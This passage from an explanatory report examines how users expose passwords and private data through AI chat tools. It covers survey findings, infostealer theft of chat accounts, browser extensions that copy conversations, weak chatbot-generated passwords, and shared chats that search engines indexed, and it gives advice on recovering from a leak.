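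*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) has the best figures on what ordinary users say they do. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (36%) used a chat tool at least weekly. After dropouts and quality checks, 906 of these weekly users remained, of whom 601 used chat tools at work and 763 in their free time. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they may be more at ease online than the average adult.

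The survey asked how often people redact sensitive information, for example by changing names.

| Answer | At work | In free time |
|---|---|---|
| I enter nothing sensitive | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always redact | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Sometimes redact | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Rarely redact | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Never redact | 18.8% | 25.8% |

The paper's abstract counts people who enter nothing sensitive among the half of users who sanitise their data. Among those who do enter sensitive information, 134 of 428 (31%) always redact it at work. In their free time, 99 of 483 (20%) always redact it and 41% never do.

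More than 92% of people said they had never entered a password into an AI chat tool at work, and the same was true of bank account and passport numbers. Answers about use in their free time were similar.

In *AI is from the devil*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from an international survey of 422 people. Of the 138 who used only online chat tools, 92% said they had never shared account credentials. Among 122 people who also ran a model on their own computer, 83% said the same. This second group used online tools more often and for more purposes. Half of them gave privacy as a reason for running their own model, yet the group as a whole shared more with the online services. An answer of "never shared" may not reflect caution, since many people may never have had a task that involved a password.

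Among the regular users Grosse and Ebert surveyed, 54% did not know that data from their chats could be used to improve a model, and another 10% believed that it wasn't. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, while 77% were unsure.

This seems to conflict with the smaller UK survey, in which 76% had heard of companies training models on chats. The wording might explain the difference, because Malki and colleagues defined model training at the start, then described the practice and asked whether people had heard of it. Recognising a description is easier than knowing a fact unprompted. News coverage may also have raised awareness between the two surveys. Education doesn't explain the difference, because about 70% of each group had a degree. In both surveys, only a minority knew about opting out.

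Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 users in the United States for *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), recruiting them through social media and acquaintances. On a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the average answer was 2.4 for reading privacy policies and 2.3 for feeling well informed about how chat tools handle data. The sample was young, and 225 respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, so it doesn't represent American users in general, though one would expect such a group to be well informed.

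About 61% of respondents felt uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chat tool. When asked which details they would hesitate to share, 95% chose credit card numbers, 91% social security numbers and 70% medical information. Eighty-one percent chose "computer information", but this category combined passwords with device IDs and IP addresses, so there is no separate figure for passwords.

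About 41% of survey respondents said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a chat. Gumusel and colleagues conclude that people recognise the risks without knowing how to protect themselves. That is plausible, but the survey only asked how informed people felt and what they expected to do. It didn't test whether they could find or use a setting.

### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

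Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Surveys count people who have ever shared a password, while studies of logs count chats. Suppose that 1 chat in 400 contains a credential, roughly the rate in the shared chats from the previous section, and that every chat carries the same risk. The share of people who have disclosed at least one after *n* chats is then

1 − 0.9975ⁿ

which reaches 8% after only 33 chats and 63% after 400. Many weekly users would pass 33 chats within a year, so the survey figure of under 8% looks too low.

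Some users are almost certainly more likely than others to expose credentials in a chat. Programmers handle keys all day, while most other people don't, and a few users paste the same key repeatedly. If a small group accounts for most of the exposed credentials, the same rate per chat could come from a much smaller share of people than if everyone's risk were equal.

People also underreport what they share. Some don't want to admit to a researcher, even anonymously, that they typed in a password. Others, like Ines, don't notice that they are sharing private data. Grosse and Ebert give the example of someone who asks what to do about their depression and doesn't think of it as sharing health data.

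Finally, the surveys and the logs may both be accurate but describe different people. The chats that Mollaeefar and colleagues studied all came from share links, while the survey respondents were volunteers, most of whom may never have created a share link. To test this, researchers would have to question people and then read those same people's complete chat histories. The 2023 interviewers did a little of this, but only with chats that the participants had picked out themselves.

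### Could education alone fix this?

There is some evidence that knowing more about privacy helps. Seven participants in the study of the privacy panel said they had become more cautious or thought more about privacy, and one had begun to remove or fake private details before sending a prompt. Knowledge can also affect which product people choose. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* preferred Claude to ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time. People also redact more at work than at home, perhaps partly because employers give them rules, although the material they type at work is also different.

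The evidence is somewhat stronger against the idea that people overshare because they don't know the risks. Zhang and colleagues explained to 16 of their interviewees that a model can memorise training data and repeat it to other people. They did this one to one, with the person's own chats at hand, which is about as good as user education gets. Most remained unconcerned. Four became more worried, and three said they might change what they share. Some had a sound reason not to worry, since they believed they hadn't shared anything sensitive, but others found the risk too abstract to imagine.

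*Engagement-Optimized Care* reports that people who knew a lot about how companies handle chats were not reliably more concerned or more careful. Most of the UK respondents who knew they could opt out of having their chats used for training hadn't done so. Malki and colleagues therefore doubt that giving people more to read would help, and suggest that people learn through the tool itself. For example, a deleted chat could move to a section showing the date it will be permanently removed.

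None of these studies compared people who had been taught about the risks with a similar group who hadn't, and the improvements they report are mostly in what people said they intended to do. On this evidence, education alone looks unlikely to work, but it could still correct particular errors. Someone who learns that opting out doesn't erase what they have already shared has a reason to opt out early. Ines would gain less from such a lesson because she already knows not to hand out her password. She was looking for a fault in the file and didn't notice the password in it.

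## How do passwords, keys and chat accounts leak?

Ines's password is now in her chat history, where it does no harm until somebody else reads it. Thieves can steal it by taking over her chat account or copying the conversation from her browser. Some people type their secrets into a fake chat tool. Others ask a chat tool to make up a password and get one that a stranger could guess.

### Credentials inside files, logs and screenshots

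People usually paste credentials along with other material. In a conversation that became public in January 2024, someone who apparently worked at a pharmacy included several usernames and passwords while trying to fix problems with a prescription portal. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024), the chat also contained the app's name and the store's number. With those details, a stranger would not have to work out where the passwords belonged.

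Logs can contain credentials that don't look like passwords. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with each request so the user doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone with a copy may be able to use the account until the token expires or the site cancels it. People paste recordings of web traffic to find out why a page won't load, and these recordings may well include a session token.

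Some tokens also contain readable personal details. Okta, a company that sells sign-in and session security, examined 44,791 tokens of one common type in a collection of stolen data. It found details such as a name, email address or phone number in 17.7% of them. These details stay readable after the token expires.

Screenshots are awkward for a different reason. The user can't search one for the word "password", and hiding a value takes an image editor.

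A thief with Ines's password can open a database of customers' orders, while a thief with an API key for an AI service can run up charges on the owner's account. Okta mentions an organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through a stolen key.

The obvious safeguard is to replace the password before pasting, since the model can find a wrong port number just as easily if the last line reads `password = REMOVED`. But this only works if the user notices the password, and Ines didn't. Software can catch some credentials before they leave the browser, though a password like hers is harder to recognise than a key with a fixed format.

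Ines could also keep the password out of the file by putting it in an environment variable, a value the computer supplies to a program when it runs. OpenAI recommends this for its own API keys. Okta advises against storing keys in environment variables as plain text, because malware on the computer can read them, and prefers tokens that expire quickly. An environment variable would have let Ines paste the whole file without exposing the password, but it wouldn't have protected the password from malware.

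### Theft of the whole account

A thief who gets into Ines's chat account can read every conversation saved there, including ones she has forgotten. The simplest way in is a reused password. If another site leaks a password she also uses for her chat account, the thief can log in with it. Using a different password for each site prevents this. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, usually stops the thief too.

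Infostealers can get around both passwords and sign-in codes. This malware copies saved passwords, session tokens and settings files from a computer and sends them to a criminal. A thief with a live session token can use the account without entering the password or the code. According to SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026), infections commonly come from doctored software, malicious adverts or fake CAPTCHA pages. On one computer in Okta's data, the user had downloaded a tampered copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV.

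Criminals sell the data stolen from each computer as a "log". SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026) describes sellers who will search their logs for logins to a company or service the buyer names. Some malware already groups AI account data together. Aoki, which InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) dates to October 2026, puts sign-in data for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and others in a folder called AISessions.

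Many of the thieves seem to want free use of a paid model. *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (Arntz, 2026) describes a warning from Anthropic that thieves were using up victims' paid allowances. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company had begun locking people out of affected accounts by the end of August 2026. Thieves also gain access to the account's history, and the security firm eSentire warns that a heavy user's login can expose years of prompts and files.

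The user has to sign out every device to shut out someone who already has a session token. OpenAI warns that turning on MFA leaves existing logins open. Websites can also tie a token to one device so that a copy won't work elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports this, but each website also has to add it, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes an optional, stricter setting for consumers that shortens sessions and replaces passwords with hardware keys or passkeys, which are cryptographic keys kept by the user's devices or password manager. Users give up account recovery by email or text message, and anyone who loses both the sign-in keys and the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. For most people, that could be a bigger risk than account theft.

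### How many accounts have thieves taken?

Nobody has published a reliable count of stolen chat accounts. The available figures come from security companies that search criminals' logs and sell protection against account theft or related attacks. An early count came from Group-IB in 2023 and was reported in TechRadar's *Over 100,000 ChatGPT accounts stolen and sold on dark web*. IBM (2026) published a count for 2025 in its *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026*, which also advertises the company's security testing and incident response.

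| Who counted | What they counted | Number | What they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-IB, via TechRadar | ChatGPT logins in logs, year to mid-2023 | 101,134 | Threat intelligence |
| IBM | ChatGPT credentials exposed in 2025 | over 300,000 | Security testing and incident response |
| SOCRadar | OpenAI credential records in 2025 | over 3.1 million | Monitoring for leaked credentials |
| Okta | Unexpired Anthropic session tokens from 5,871 infected computers, August 2026 | 164 | Sign-in and session security |
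| SpyCloud, via InternetUA | WardenStealer infections, August to early November 2026 | over 130,000 | Monitoring for stolen credentials |

SOCRadar's figure is ten times IBM's for the same year. SOCRadar counted all logins to openai.com, including developers' API accounts, and it counted records rather than people, so one person can appear several times. Its data came from about 704,000 infected computers. If that number covers the whole collection, each computer supplied more than four OpenAI records on average. Some of the records also won't work, since buyers of stolen logins commonly report invalid or duplicate ones, according to SC Media.

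Okta's much smaller sample is more useful for judging how many logins still work. It contained 561 Anthropic tokens, and 164 of them (29%) had not expired on the day criminals released the data. Fewer may have actually worked, because Anthropic may have cancelled some early. But the criminals gave these logs away to attract paying customers, who may get more recent ones. Okta also found 24 API keys for AI services that were still valid.

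Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, reported a separate SOCRadar finding of AI logins from 80,000 organisations. SOCRadar presumably counted an organisation if it found even one employee's login, so the total doesn't mean that thieves broke into 80,000 companies.

Police action helps for a while. In May 2025 an international operation took down much of the network behind Lumma, then the most common infostealer. SOCRadar's count for AI and developer platforms fell from 953,000 in the first quarter to 553,000 in the third, but rose to 857,000 in the fourth.

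### The strangers' passwords of January 2024

Chase Whiteside, a ChatGPT user in Brooklyn, found the pharmacy worker's passwords in his own chat history. He had asked for help naming some colours, and when he returned from a short break, the history contained conversations he had never had, including the one about the prescription portal. He sent screenshots to Ars Technica, which reported that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations. The report was believable because a bug in March 2023 had shown users the titles of other people's chats.

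OpenAI investigated and instead found successful logins to Whiteside's account from Sri Lanka, where someone had created the conversations in the same period. A company representative said this looked like a known scheme in which people pool accounts to give others free access to ChatGPT. If so, strangers had been using Whiteside's account, and ChatGPT had shown him its actual history.

Whiteside doubted this. His password had nine characters of mixed types, and he said he used it elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. But he had still reused it once, and an infostealer would have copied it however strong it was. He also said the chats had appeared all at once. That sounds like a bug, but it could also happen if his browser had only just refreshed the list.

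OpenAI's explanation is probably right, since it accounts for both the foreign logins and the mixture of unrelated conversations. But outsiders couldn't verify it, because only OpenAI had the login records, and a stolen password was less embarrassing for the company than a leak. At the time, ChatGPT gave Whiteside no way to see recent logins. According to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*, users can now see the device, approximate location and sign-in time of active sessions, though the list can be incomplete and leaves out sessions that have recently ended.

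The original story, that ChatGPT leaked users' conversations and passwords, is still online despite the correction. BGR's *Don’t give ChatGPT your passwords* (2024) added OpenAI's statement and changed the headline, but kept the original article underneath. The Decoder's *ChatGPT user finds other people's private conversations and passwords in his history* reports only the original story. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, mentions OpenAI's explanation in its incident register, but titles the entry *ChatGPT Data Leak Exposes User Conversations and Credentials* (2024).

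OpenAI would have had to fix the problem if a bug had caused it, but a stolen account required Whiteside to change his password. The pharmacy had to change its own passwords either way, because strangers had read them.

### Browser extensions that copy conversations

A browser extension can read an encrypted chat page because the browser has to decrypt the text to display it. In December 2025 Koi, which sells software for detecting risky extensions, reported that Urban VPN Proxy had been copying users' AI conversations since July. The extension was marketed as protecting privacy, had about six million Chrome users and carried Google's "Featured" badge.

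On ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat sites, the Urban VPN extension inserted its own code into the page and replaced the browser functions that send and receive data. Every prompt and reply then passed through that code, which sent copies to Urban VPN's servers. The copying continued even if users turned off both the VPN and "AI protection", a feature that warned them about sharing personal details with chat tools. They could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

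Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the publisher, for a total of over 8 million users. Anyone who had the extension in both Chrome and Edge would count twice, and some of these users may never have opened a chat tool.

Many users had installed the extension before it began copying chats. The new code arrived in an automatic update on 9 July 2025, and Koi says existing users never saw the revised consent screen. The privacy policy disclosed that the company collected prompts and shared them for "marketing analytics". The publisher is affiliated with the data broker BiScience. Koi doesn't report that anyone searched the chats for passwords, but the copied chats would have included Ines's file.

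In a similar case in July 2026, a browser extension called "Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain", with about 100,000 users, took chats from nine AI platforms, according to 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере*.

Checking an extension before installing it offers limited protection because an update can change what it does. Using chat tools in a separate browser profile with no extensions is safer, and employers can allow only approved extensions in work browsers.

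### Imitation chat tools

Some browser extensions copy the look of a legitimate AI product. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two that imitated AITOPIA's chat sidebar and together had over 900,000 downloads. The sidebar worked as users expected, but in the background the extensions collected conversations from open ChatGPT and DeepSeek pages. Every 30 minutes, they sent these to the attackers, along with the addresses of the user's browser tabs. Web addresses sometimes contain session tokens, so the attackers may have gained access to other accounts.

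The extensions asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". Microsoft found that later updates turned collection back on for users who had refused. It detected activity from the extensions at more than 20,000 business customers. OX Security says the extensions took complete conversations, while Microsoft describes excerpts. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* later reported that both extensions were no longer in the Chrome store.

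A sensible answer doesn't prove that a chat tool is genuine, since an imitation can forward the question to a real model. If OpenAI was right about the shared accounts, the pharmacy worker may have used an unofficial service of this kind without knowing whose account held the chats. The best protection is to reach any app or extension through a link on the provider's own website. A "Featured" badge is not enough, because the larger of the two imitations had one.

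### Passwords that a chat tool makes up

Suppose Ines realises her mistake and asks the same chat for a new password. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, a set of tests from 2026, shows why she shouldn't. Researchers at the security company sent Claude Opus 4.6 "Please generate a password" in 50 separate conversations. They got only 30 different passwords, and 18 of the 50 responses gave the same one, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`.

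A proper password generator gives every character the same chance, while a language model favours the characters it predicts are likely to come next. The resulting password can still look strong, and common strength meters rated one of this kind as excellent.

Irregular measured the difference in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker roughly needs. If the possible characters at one position have probabilities *p*, the entropy of that position is

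H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A character picked at random from 70 equally likely options has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a 16-character password has about 98 bits. About half of Claude's passwords began with G, which reduced the first position to 2.08 bits. Across all positions, Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, or roughly 134 million guesses.

The researchers used GPT-5.2's output probabilities to estimate the entropy of a 20-character password it generated. They estimated about 20 bits, which means an attacker would need around a million guesses. A random password of that length would have more than 120 bits.

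The estimate of 27 bits probably overstates the strength of Claude's passwords, because adding up the positions ignores that one character helps predict the next. An attacker who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time in this test. Websites often protect weak passwords by blocking repeated guesses, but that doesn't help when the first guess is correct.

Ines might not get the same results, because the researchers reached Claude through an API, without the instructions that the consumer app adds, and newer models have since replaced both models above. Changing the model's randomness setting didn't solve the problem. At the highest setting Claude allows, the password it produced most often still came up twice in ten attempts.

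Tools that can run programs can call a proper password generator, but they don't always. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually called one when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but made up a password itself when they asked it to "suggest" one.

Ines should use the generator in a password manager. Gemini 3 Pro advised users not to use the passwords it generated because they had passed through servers. Irregular considers this the wrong reason, but it is also valid, because the chat history stores any password made in a chat.

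### What to do after a leak

Ines should start with the database and leave the chat until last. Setting a new password also cancels the old one, but cancelling and replacing an API key are separate steps. Deleting the old key first is safest. If a live service depends on the key, she might switch it to a new key before deleting the old one, but only if there is no sign of misuse and the switch takes only minutes.

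If an infostealer may be involved, she has to clean the computer first or make the changes from another device. SOCRadar warns that malware still running on the computer sends each new password to the thief. She should also change her chat password and sign out of all sessions. OpenAI says the sign-out can take up to 30 minutes. OpenAI's list of sessions doesn't cover connected apps or its command-line programming tool, so she needs to check those separately.

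Next, she should find out whether anyone else used the old password. The database's logs may show connections from unfamiliar addresses or large downloads. For an API key, she should check usage and charges. She should also look for new user accounts or keys, because a thief who created one can still get in after the password changes. She can check the chat to see exactly what she pasted and when.

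She should delete the chat only after changing the password. Deleting it first would have left the old password working and removed only the copy she could see. An extension's operator, a thief who had already opened her account, or a leaky provider could also have a copy.

Deletion may also come too late. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put traceable cloud keys into AI prompts. Some keys leaked, and whoever obtained them began testing them within hours. McDaniel, whose employer sells tools for finding leaked credentials, also advises replacing anything someone may have pasted. Deleting the chat afterwards is still worthwhile because it also contains the server's address and Ines's user name, which she is less likely to change.

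## How did shared chats end up in search results?

Suppose Ines still hasn't noticed the password in her chat and sends a share link to a friend who knows databases. He spots the wrong port number, then posts the link on a public forum to help others with the same problem. Forum readers can now open the chat, and a search engine may list it.

In 2025 and 2026, search engines listed shared conversations from ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Claude. Users had shared these chats themselves, often without expecting strangers to find them, and no attacker had broken into the services.

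### From the share button to the search result

When someone shares a chat from a personal account, the provider puts a copy of the entire conversation so far, called a snapshot, on a separate web page. Ines's friend therefore receives the whole configuration file, even if she only wanted him to check the last answer. Later messages aren't included unless the user updates the snapshot.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, uploaded files and images can appear in a shared conversation, while Claude leaves attached files out. But Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* warns that if someone has linked financial accounts to Claude, any figures from those accounts in the conversation are visible to everyone with the link.

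The page's address is very hard to guess. Toreon's *Leaking Secrets with AI* (2025), an article by a security firm, shows that it ends in a long, random-looking ID. If an ID has 30 random characters with 16 possible values each, there are

16³⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶

possible addresses. Even if users had shared 100 million chats, someone trying a billion addresses a second would need about 400 billion years on average to find one.

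Strangers therefore have to get the address from somewhere else. Search engines use crawlers, programs that open web pages and follow the links on them. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* points out that search engines don't automatically know about a new page. The site's owner can submit the address, for example in a list called a sitemap. Otherwise a crawler has to find a link to the page, perhaps in the friend's forum post.

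The search engine can then add the page to its index, the catalogue it draws results from. A site's owner can prevent this with noindex, an instruction to leave the page out. Google's *Block Search Indexing with noindex* says that Google will drop a page from its results once its crawler reads the instruction, even if other sites link to the page.

### Why blocking the crawler can fail

A site's owner can also use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of the site that crawlers shouldn't open. The file only controls whether a crawler opens a page, so it isn't stronger protection than noindex, though it may look that way. If Google finds a blocked page's address on a forum, it can list the address without opening the page.

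If robots.txt blocks a crawler from opening a page, the crawler can't read the page's noindex instruction, so the instruction has no effect. Google's documentation warns site owners about this.

A listing of this kind shouldn't include the chat's text, because Google hasn't read it. Nobody could find Ines's chat by searching for her server's name. But people can search for every listed page in one part of a website, then open the results one by one. Reddit users found Claude chats this way in July 2026.

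### ChatGPT's "discoverable" box

Until April 2025, OpenAI's help page said that search engines did not index shared ChatGPT links. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares archived copies of the page from 26 and 28 April. According to the later copy, users could choose to have a link indexed. To do so, they ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" when they created the link. A warning explained that the chat could then appear in web searches, but CPO Magazine describes it as small and grey.

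In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT chats in Google's results. On 31 July, OpenAI removed the checkbox that let users make shared chats searchable. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment and acknowledged that people could too easily share things by accident.

According to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, a researcher later collected a far larger set of the chats Google had listed than the first count had covered. The set included discussions of confidential contracts and relationship problems, but also many requests for LinkedIn posts. Some of these users may have been happy to have readers, so the total doesn't measure how many people ticked the box by mistake.

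Google had indexed the shared chat pages, which made their text searchable. On 1 August, Toreon searched the shared chats for a common API key label and found conversations that contained keys.

### Grok and Meta AI

Grok had no checkbox for users to choose whether their shared chats could appear in search results. In August, *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported that xAI, the company behind Grok, was opening every shared chat to search engines without telling users. Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 of these chats. Martin's team at Forbes saw intimate medical questions, people's names and at least one password. Uploaded images and spreadsheets were also accessible.

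Even Nathan Lambert, a scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, was surprised to learn from Forbes that a summary of his blog posts, which he had shared with his team, was on Google. Marketers, however, were discussing how to share Grok chats to promote businesses in search results, so an unknown number of the 370,000 chats were meant to appear there.

The share feature in Meta's AI app posted conversations to a public feed called Discover. According to Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, people published text, audio and images there in June 2025, seemingly by accident. Nolan (2025) adds in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that Google also indexed chats from the feed. Even if a noindex instruction had kept the chats out of Google, they would still have been public in the feed.

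### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic tried to keep shared chats out of search engines by blocking crawlers with robots.txt and not giving them a list of the chats' addresses. Even so, Google had indexed just under 600 Claude chats by September 2025, according to *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025). Uploaded files stayed private, but some of Claude's replies quoted them. The chats later disappeared from Google's results.

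Ten months later, shared chats appeared in search results again. *Think before you link* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's review of the case, cites reports of more than 200 Claude chats. WIRED found about 612 results on Bing after Google had stopped showing any. The robots.txt block had been in place since at least the previous September.

Reports differ on whether the pages had a noindex instruction. WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of them. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* reports that the instruction was present on 27 July in the header, which is information a server sends along with a page. Both could be right if WIRED checked only the page's code. Search Engine Journal couldn't confirm that the header was there before the chats appeared on Google. Google's crawler couldn't have read the header anyway while it was blocked from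 the pages.

Claude's artifacts, the documents and small apps people make with it, have separate public addresses. The robots.txt file didn't block those addresses. Axios could still find artifacts on Google after the chats had disappeared, and Mishcon de Reya found some in August.

Some news reports mixed what reporters had seen with claims from social media. *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes documents that Futurism reviewed through Google. *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* (Ancell, 2026) describes one database that Cybernews opened, but takes its most alarming items from a website's account of a post on X. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) and a 404 Media article quoted in *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable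 on Google* (Schneier, 2026) both use the word "reportedly" when mentioning wallet keys.

| Material | Basis for the report |
|---|---|
| Clinical trial results with patients' names | seen by Harrison Dupré |
| Names and phone numbers of primary school children | seen by Harrison Dupré |
| Apparent apartment access codes | seen by Ancell |
| API keys and US social security numbers | post on X, repeated by Ancell |
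| Cryptocurrency wallet keys | "reportedly", in Nolan and Schneier |

Reporters couldn't always tell whether the documents they saw were genuine. Axios, for example, couldn't verify who had made the artifacts it viewed or whether their contents were accurate.

The claims about keys are unconfirmed but plausible. Toreon had found API keys in shared Claude chats a year earlier. In Mollaeefar and colleagues' study, roughly 1 shared chat in 400 contained a credential. At that rate, Bing's 612 results would contain one or two credentials, and Grok's 370,000 chats would contain more than 900. The study didn't include Claude or Grok, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

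### Who was responsible?

Anthropic responded in July 2026 that users decide whether to make a chat public, and that nobody could guess the links or come across them unless users had passed them on. It is right that nobody could guess the links, but the claim about coming across them is weaker, because someone other than the chat's creator can post the link. Ines sent hers to one friend. Martin also interviewed a user whose work chat was on Google and who denied having posted it online. A recipient may have posted it, or the user may have forgotten doing so, but either way the user hadn't knowingly made it available to a search engine.

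In Claude's share window, users saw that the link was "public" and that anyone with the link could view the chat. Neither the window nor Anthropic's help page at the time, *Share and unshare chats*, mentioned search engines. Mishcon de Reya considers it reasonable to read "anyone with a link" as meaning only the people who receive it. Even a user who read the whole window could have expected only those people to see the chat.

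Google maintained that publishers control what search engines index, and its spokesperson told WIRED that the company gives site owners clear controls and always respects them. Anthropic could have kept the chats out of Google with a noindex instruction that the crawler could read. But it had asked crawlers not to open the pages, and Google listed them anyway. Google documents this behaviour, but it still chooses to list pages it has been asked not to open. Google had also faced the problem as a publisher in 2023, when it removed conversations with Bard, its chatbot at the time, from search results.

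Critics wanted Anthropic to keep shared chats out of search results by default. One Reddit user quoted by Ancell argued that any product with one-click public links should use noindex unless the owner chooses to have the page listed. Others replied that people had knowingly made their links public. The critics have the better argument, because their default would still let users list a chat on Google if they wanted to. Without it, a user who meant to show a chat to one colleague may not learn that it was listed until a stranger has read it.

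Anthropic could have prevented the Claude listings more easily than the other companies involved. It knew from the 2025 case that its block didn't work reliably, and it could have fixed the problem with a standard instruction that Google and Bing both document.

### Why explicit warnings failed

ChatGPT kept shared chats out of search unless the user ticked a box, and text on the screen explained what ticking it meant. Critics later asked Anthropic for roughly the same safeguards, but Google had still listed tens of thousands of ChatGPT chats with them in place.

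This doesn't prove that ChatGPT's design was worse than Claude's. A fair comparison would need the number of chats people shared on each service and how many of those they wanted strangers to find. Even a rare mistake can affect many chats on a large service. If ten million people had each shared one chat and 1% had ticked the box by accident, 100,000 chats would have become searchable.

The design of the checkbox probably made mistakes more likely. "Discoverable" is a vague word, and the explanation was easy to miss. The checkbox also appeared while people were getting a link to send, so some may have thought the link wouldn't work unless they ticked it. Windows Central suggests that others ticked it out of habit.

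Claude's artifacts are a second example. Before publishing one, a user had to accept a clear warning that anybody online could open it and that search engines might list it. Some of the artifacts on Google, such as personal websites, were clearly meant for an audience, but Axios also found business plans and diagrams of companies' computer systems. Axios couldn't ask the people who made them, so it's unclear how many had misunderstood the warning.

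A clear notice gives careful readers a fair choice, which Claude's chat window didn't offer. But a clear notice doesn't mean that everyone who clicked past it wanted the result. People who don't read the notice get the default, and ChatGPT's default was safe until they ticked the box. Putting publishing on a separate page, away from the button for sending a link to a friend, would probably have prevented more of these mistakes than larger type.

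### Why removal is incomplete

If Ines finds her chat on Google, she should change the database password first and then turn off the link. The page stops working immediately, but the search result may remain until Google crawls the page again. Anthropic recommends using Google's tool for removing outdated content to remove the result sooner.

Removing a shared chat from one search engine's results doesn't make it private. Nolan found in July 2026 that anyone with the link could still open many Claude chats after Google had stopped listing them. Each search engine also keeps its own index, which is why WIRED could still find chats on Bing.

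Other organisations may also have saved the page. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. After the ChatGPT case, nearly 50,000 shared chats disappeared from Google, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 in the Wayback Machine. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI had asked Google to remove the chats but had not asked the Archive. The Wayback Machine also holds Claude and Grok chats. The figure in 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* is a combined total for several tools.

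An archive can also lead people to chats that are still online. Toreon took the addresses of Claude chats from the Wayback Machine, downloaded the conversations from Claude's own site and found keys in them. Turning off a link prevents this kind of download, so it is worth doing even when an archive already has a copy.

Recipients and researchers can also have copies that Ines can't delete. When someone continues a shared ChatGPT conversation, ChatGPT saves a separate copy in that person's account, and deleting the original link doesn't remove it. Researchers have also collected shared chats, including the sample of about 100,000 that Mollaeefar and colleagues analysed.

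### Safer ways to share

Anthropic has since adopted the critics' main proposal. According to its help page, every shared Claude chat page carried a noindex instruction by December 2026. The help page doesn't mention robots.txt, and the instruction can work on Google only if Anthropic has also lifted the block that Search Engine Journal found. OpenAI now says its shared pages are not intended for search engines. Neither measure stops someone who finds a link on a forum from opening the chat, and some crawlers ignore noindex.

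Sharing a chat only with named recipients protects it much better. Anthropic's *Share a chat with specific people* describes what is now Claude's default: the user enters email addresses, and only those people can open the chat. If Ines's friend had posted such a link, forum readers could not have opened the chat and a crawler would have found nothing to index. The friend could still have copied the text into his post. To open the chat, he would have needed a Claude account under the exact address she entered, which is inconvenient for a quick question about a port number. Users can still choose a public link instead.

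OpenAI doesn't let users restrict a ChatGPT link to specific people. Links from business workspaces open only for members of the same workspace. However, these links can include messages added after sharing, so an employee who continues the chat may show colleagues more than intended.

Links could also expire. DuckDuckGo limits shared chats to 30 days, according to *Sharing Chats in Duck.ai*, while ChatGPT has no setting for an expiry date. A month is long enough for a crawler or an archive to copy the page, so expiry mainly helps with links that people have forgotten. It also breaks links that someone meant to keep, such as a link in a forum post to a worked answer.

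The provider could scan a chat for credentials before creating a share link and warn the user if it finds any. The warning could still keep a stranger from reading a secret the user may have pasted weeks earlier. The provider already has the text, so the scan needn't send it to anyone new. A scanner would miss some passwords, though, and people would learn to ignore it after false alarms. OpenAI asks users to review the conversation themselves in its instructions for sharing.

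Sharing less of the chat is simpler. ChatGPT can limit a link to a single response, and Duck.ai has a similar option. Ines could have sent her friend the explanation of the wrong port without the file above it, although she would still have needed to check that the response didn't repeat her password.

Claude and ChatGPT also have a settings page that lists a user's shared chats, which is the quickest way to find an old link. ChatGPT users can delete all their links there at once. Claude's list shows when the user shared each chat and who has access. Unsharing a Claude chat doesn't unpublish artifacts made in it, so the user has to unpublish those separately.

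## Can the companies that receive a chat keep it secret?

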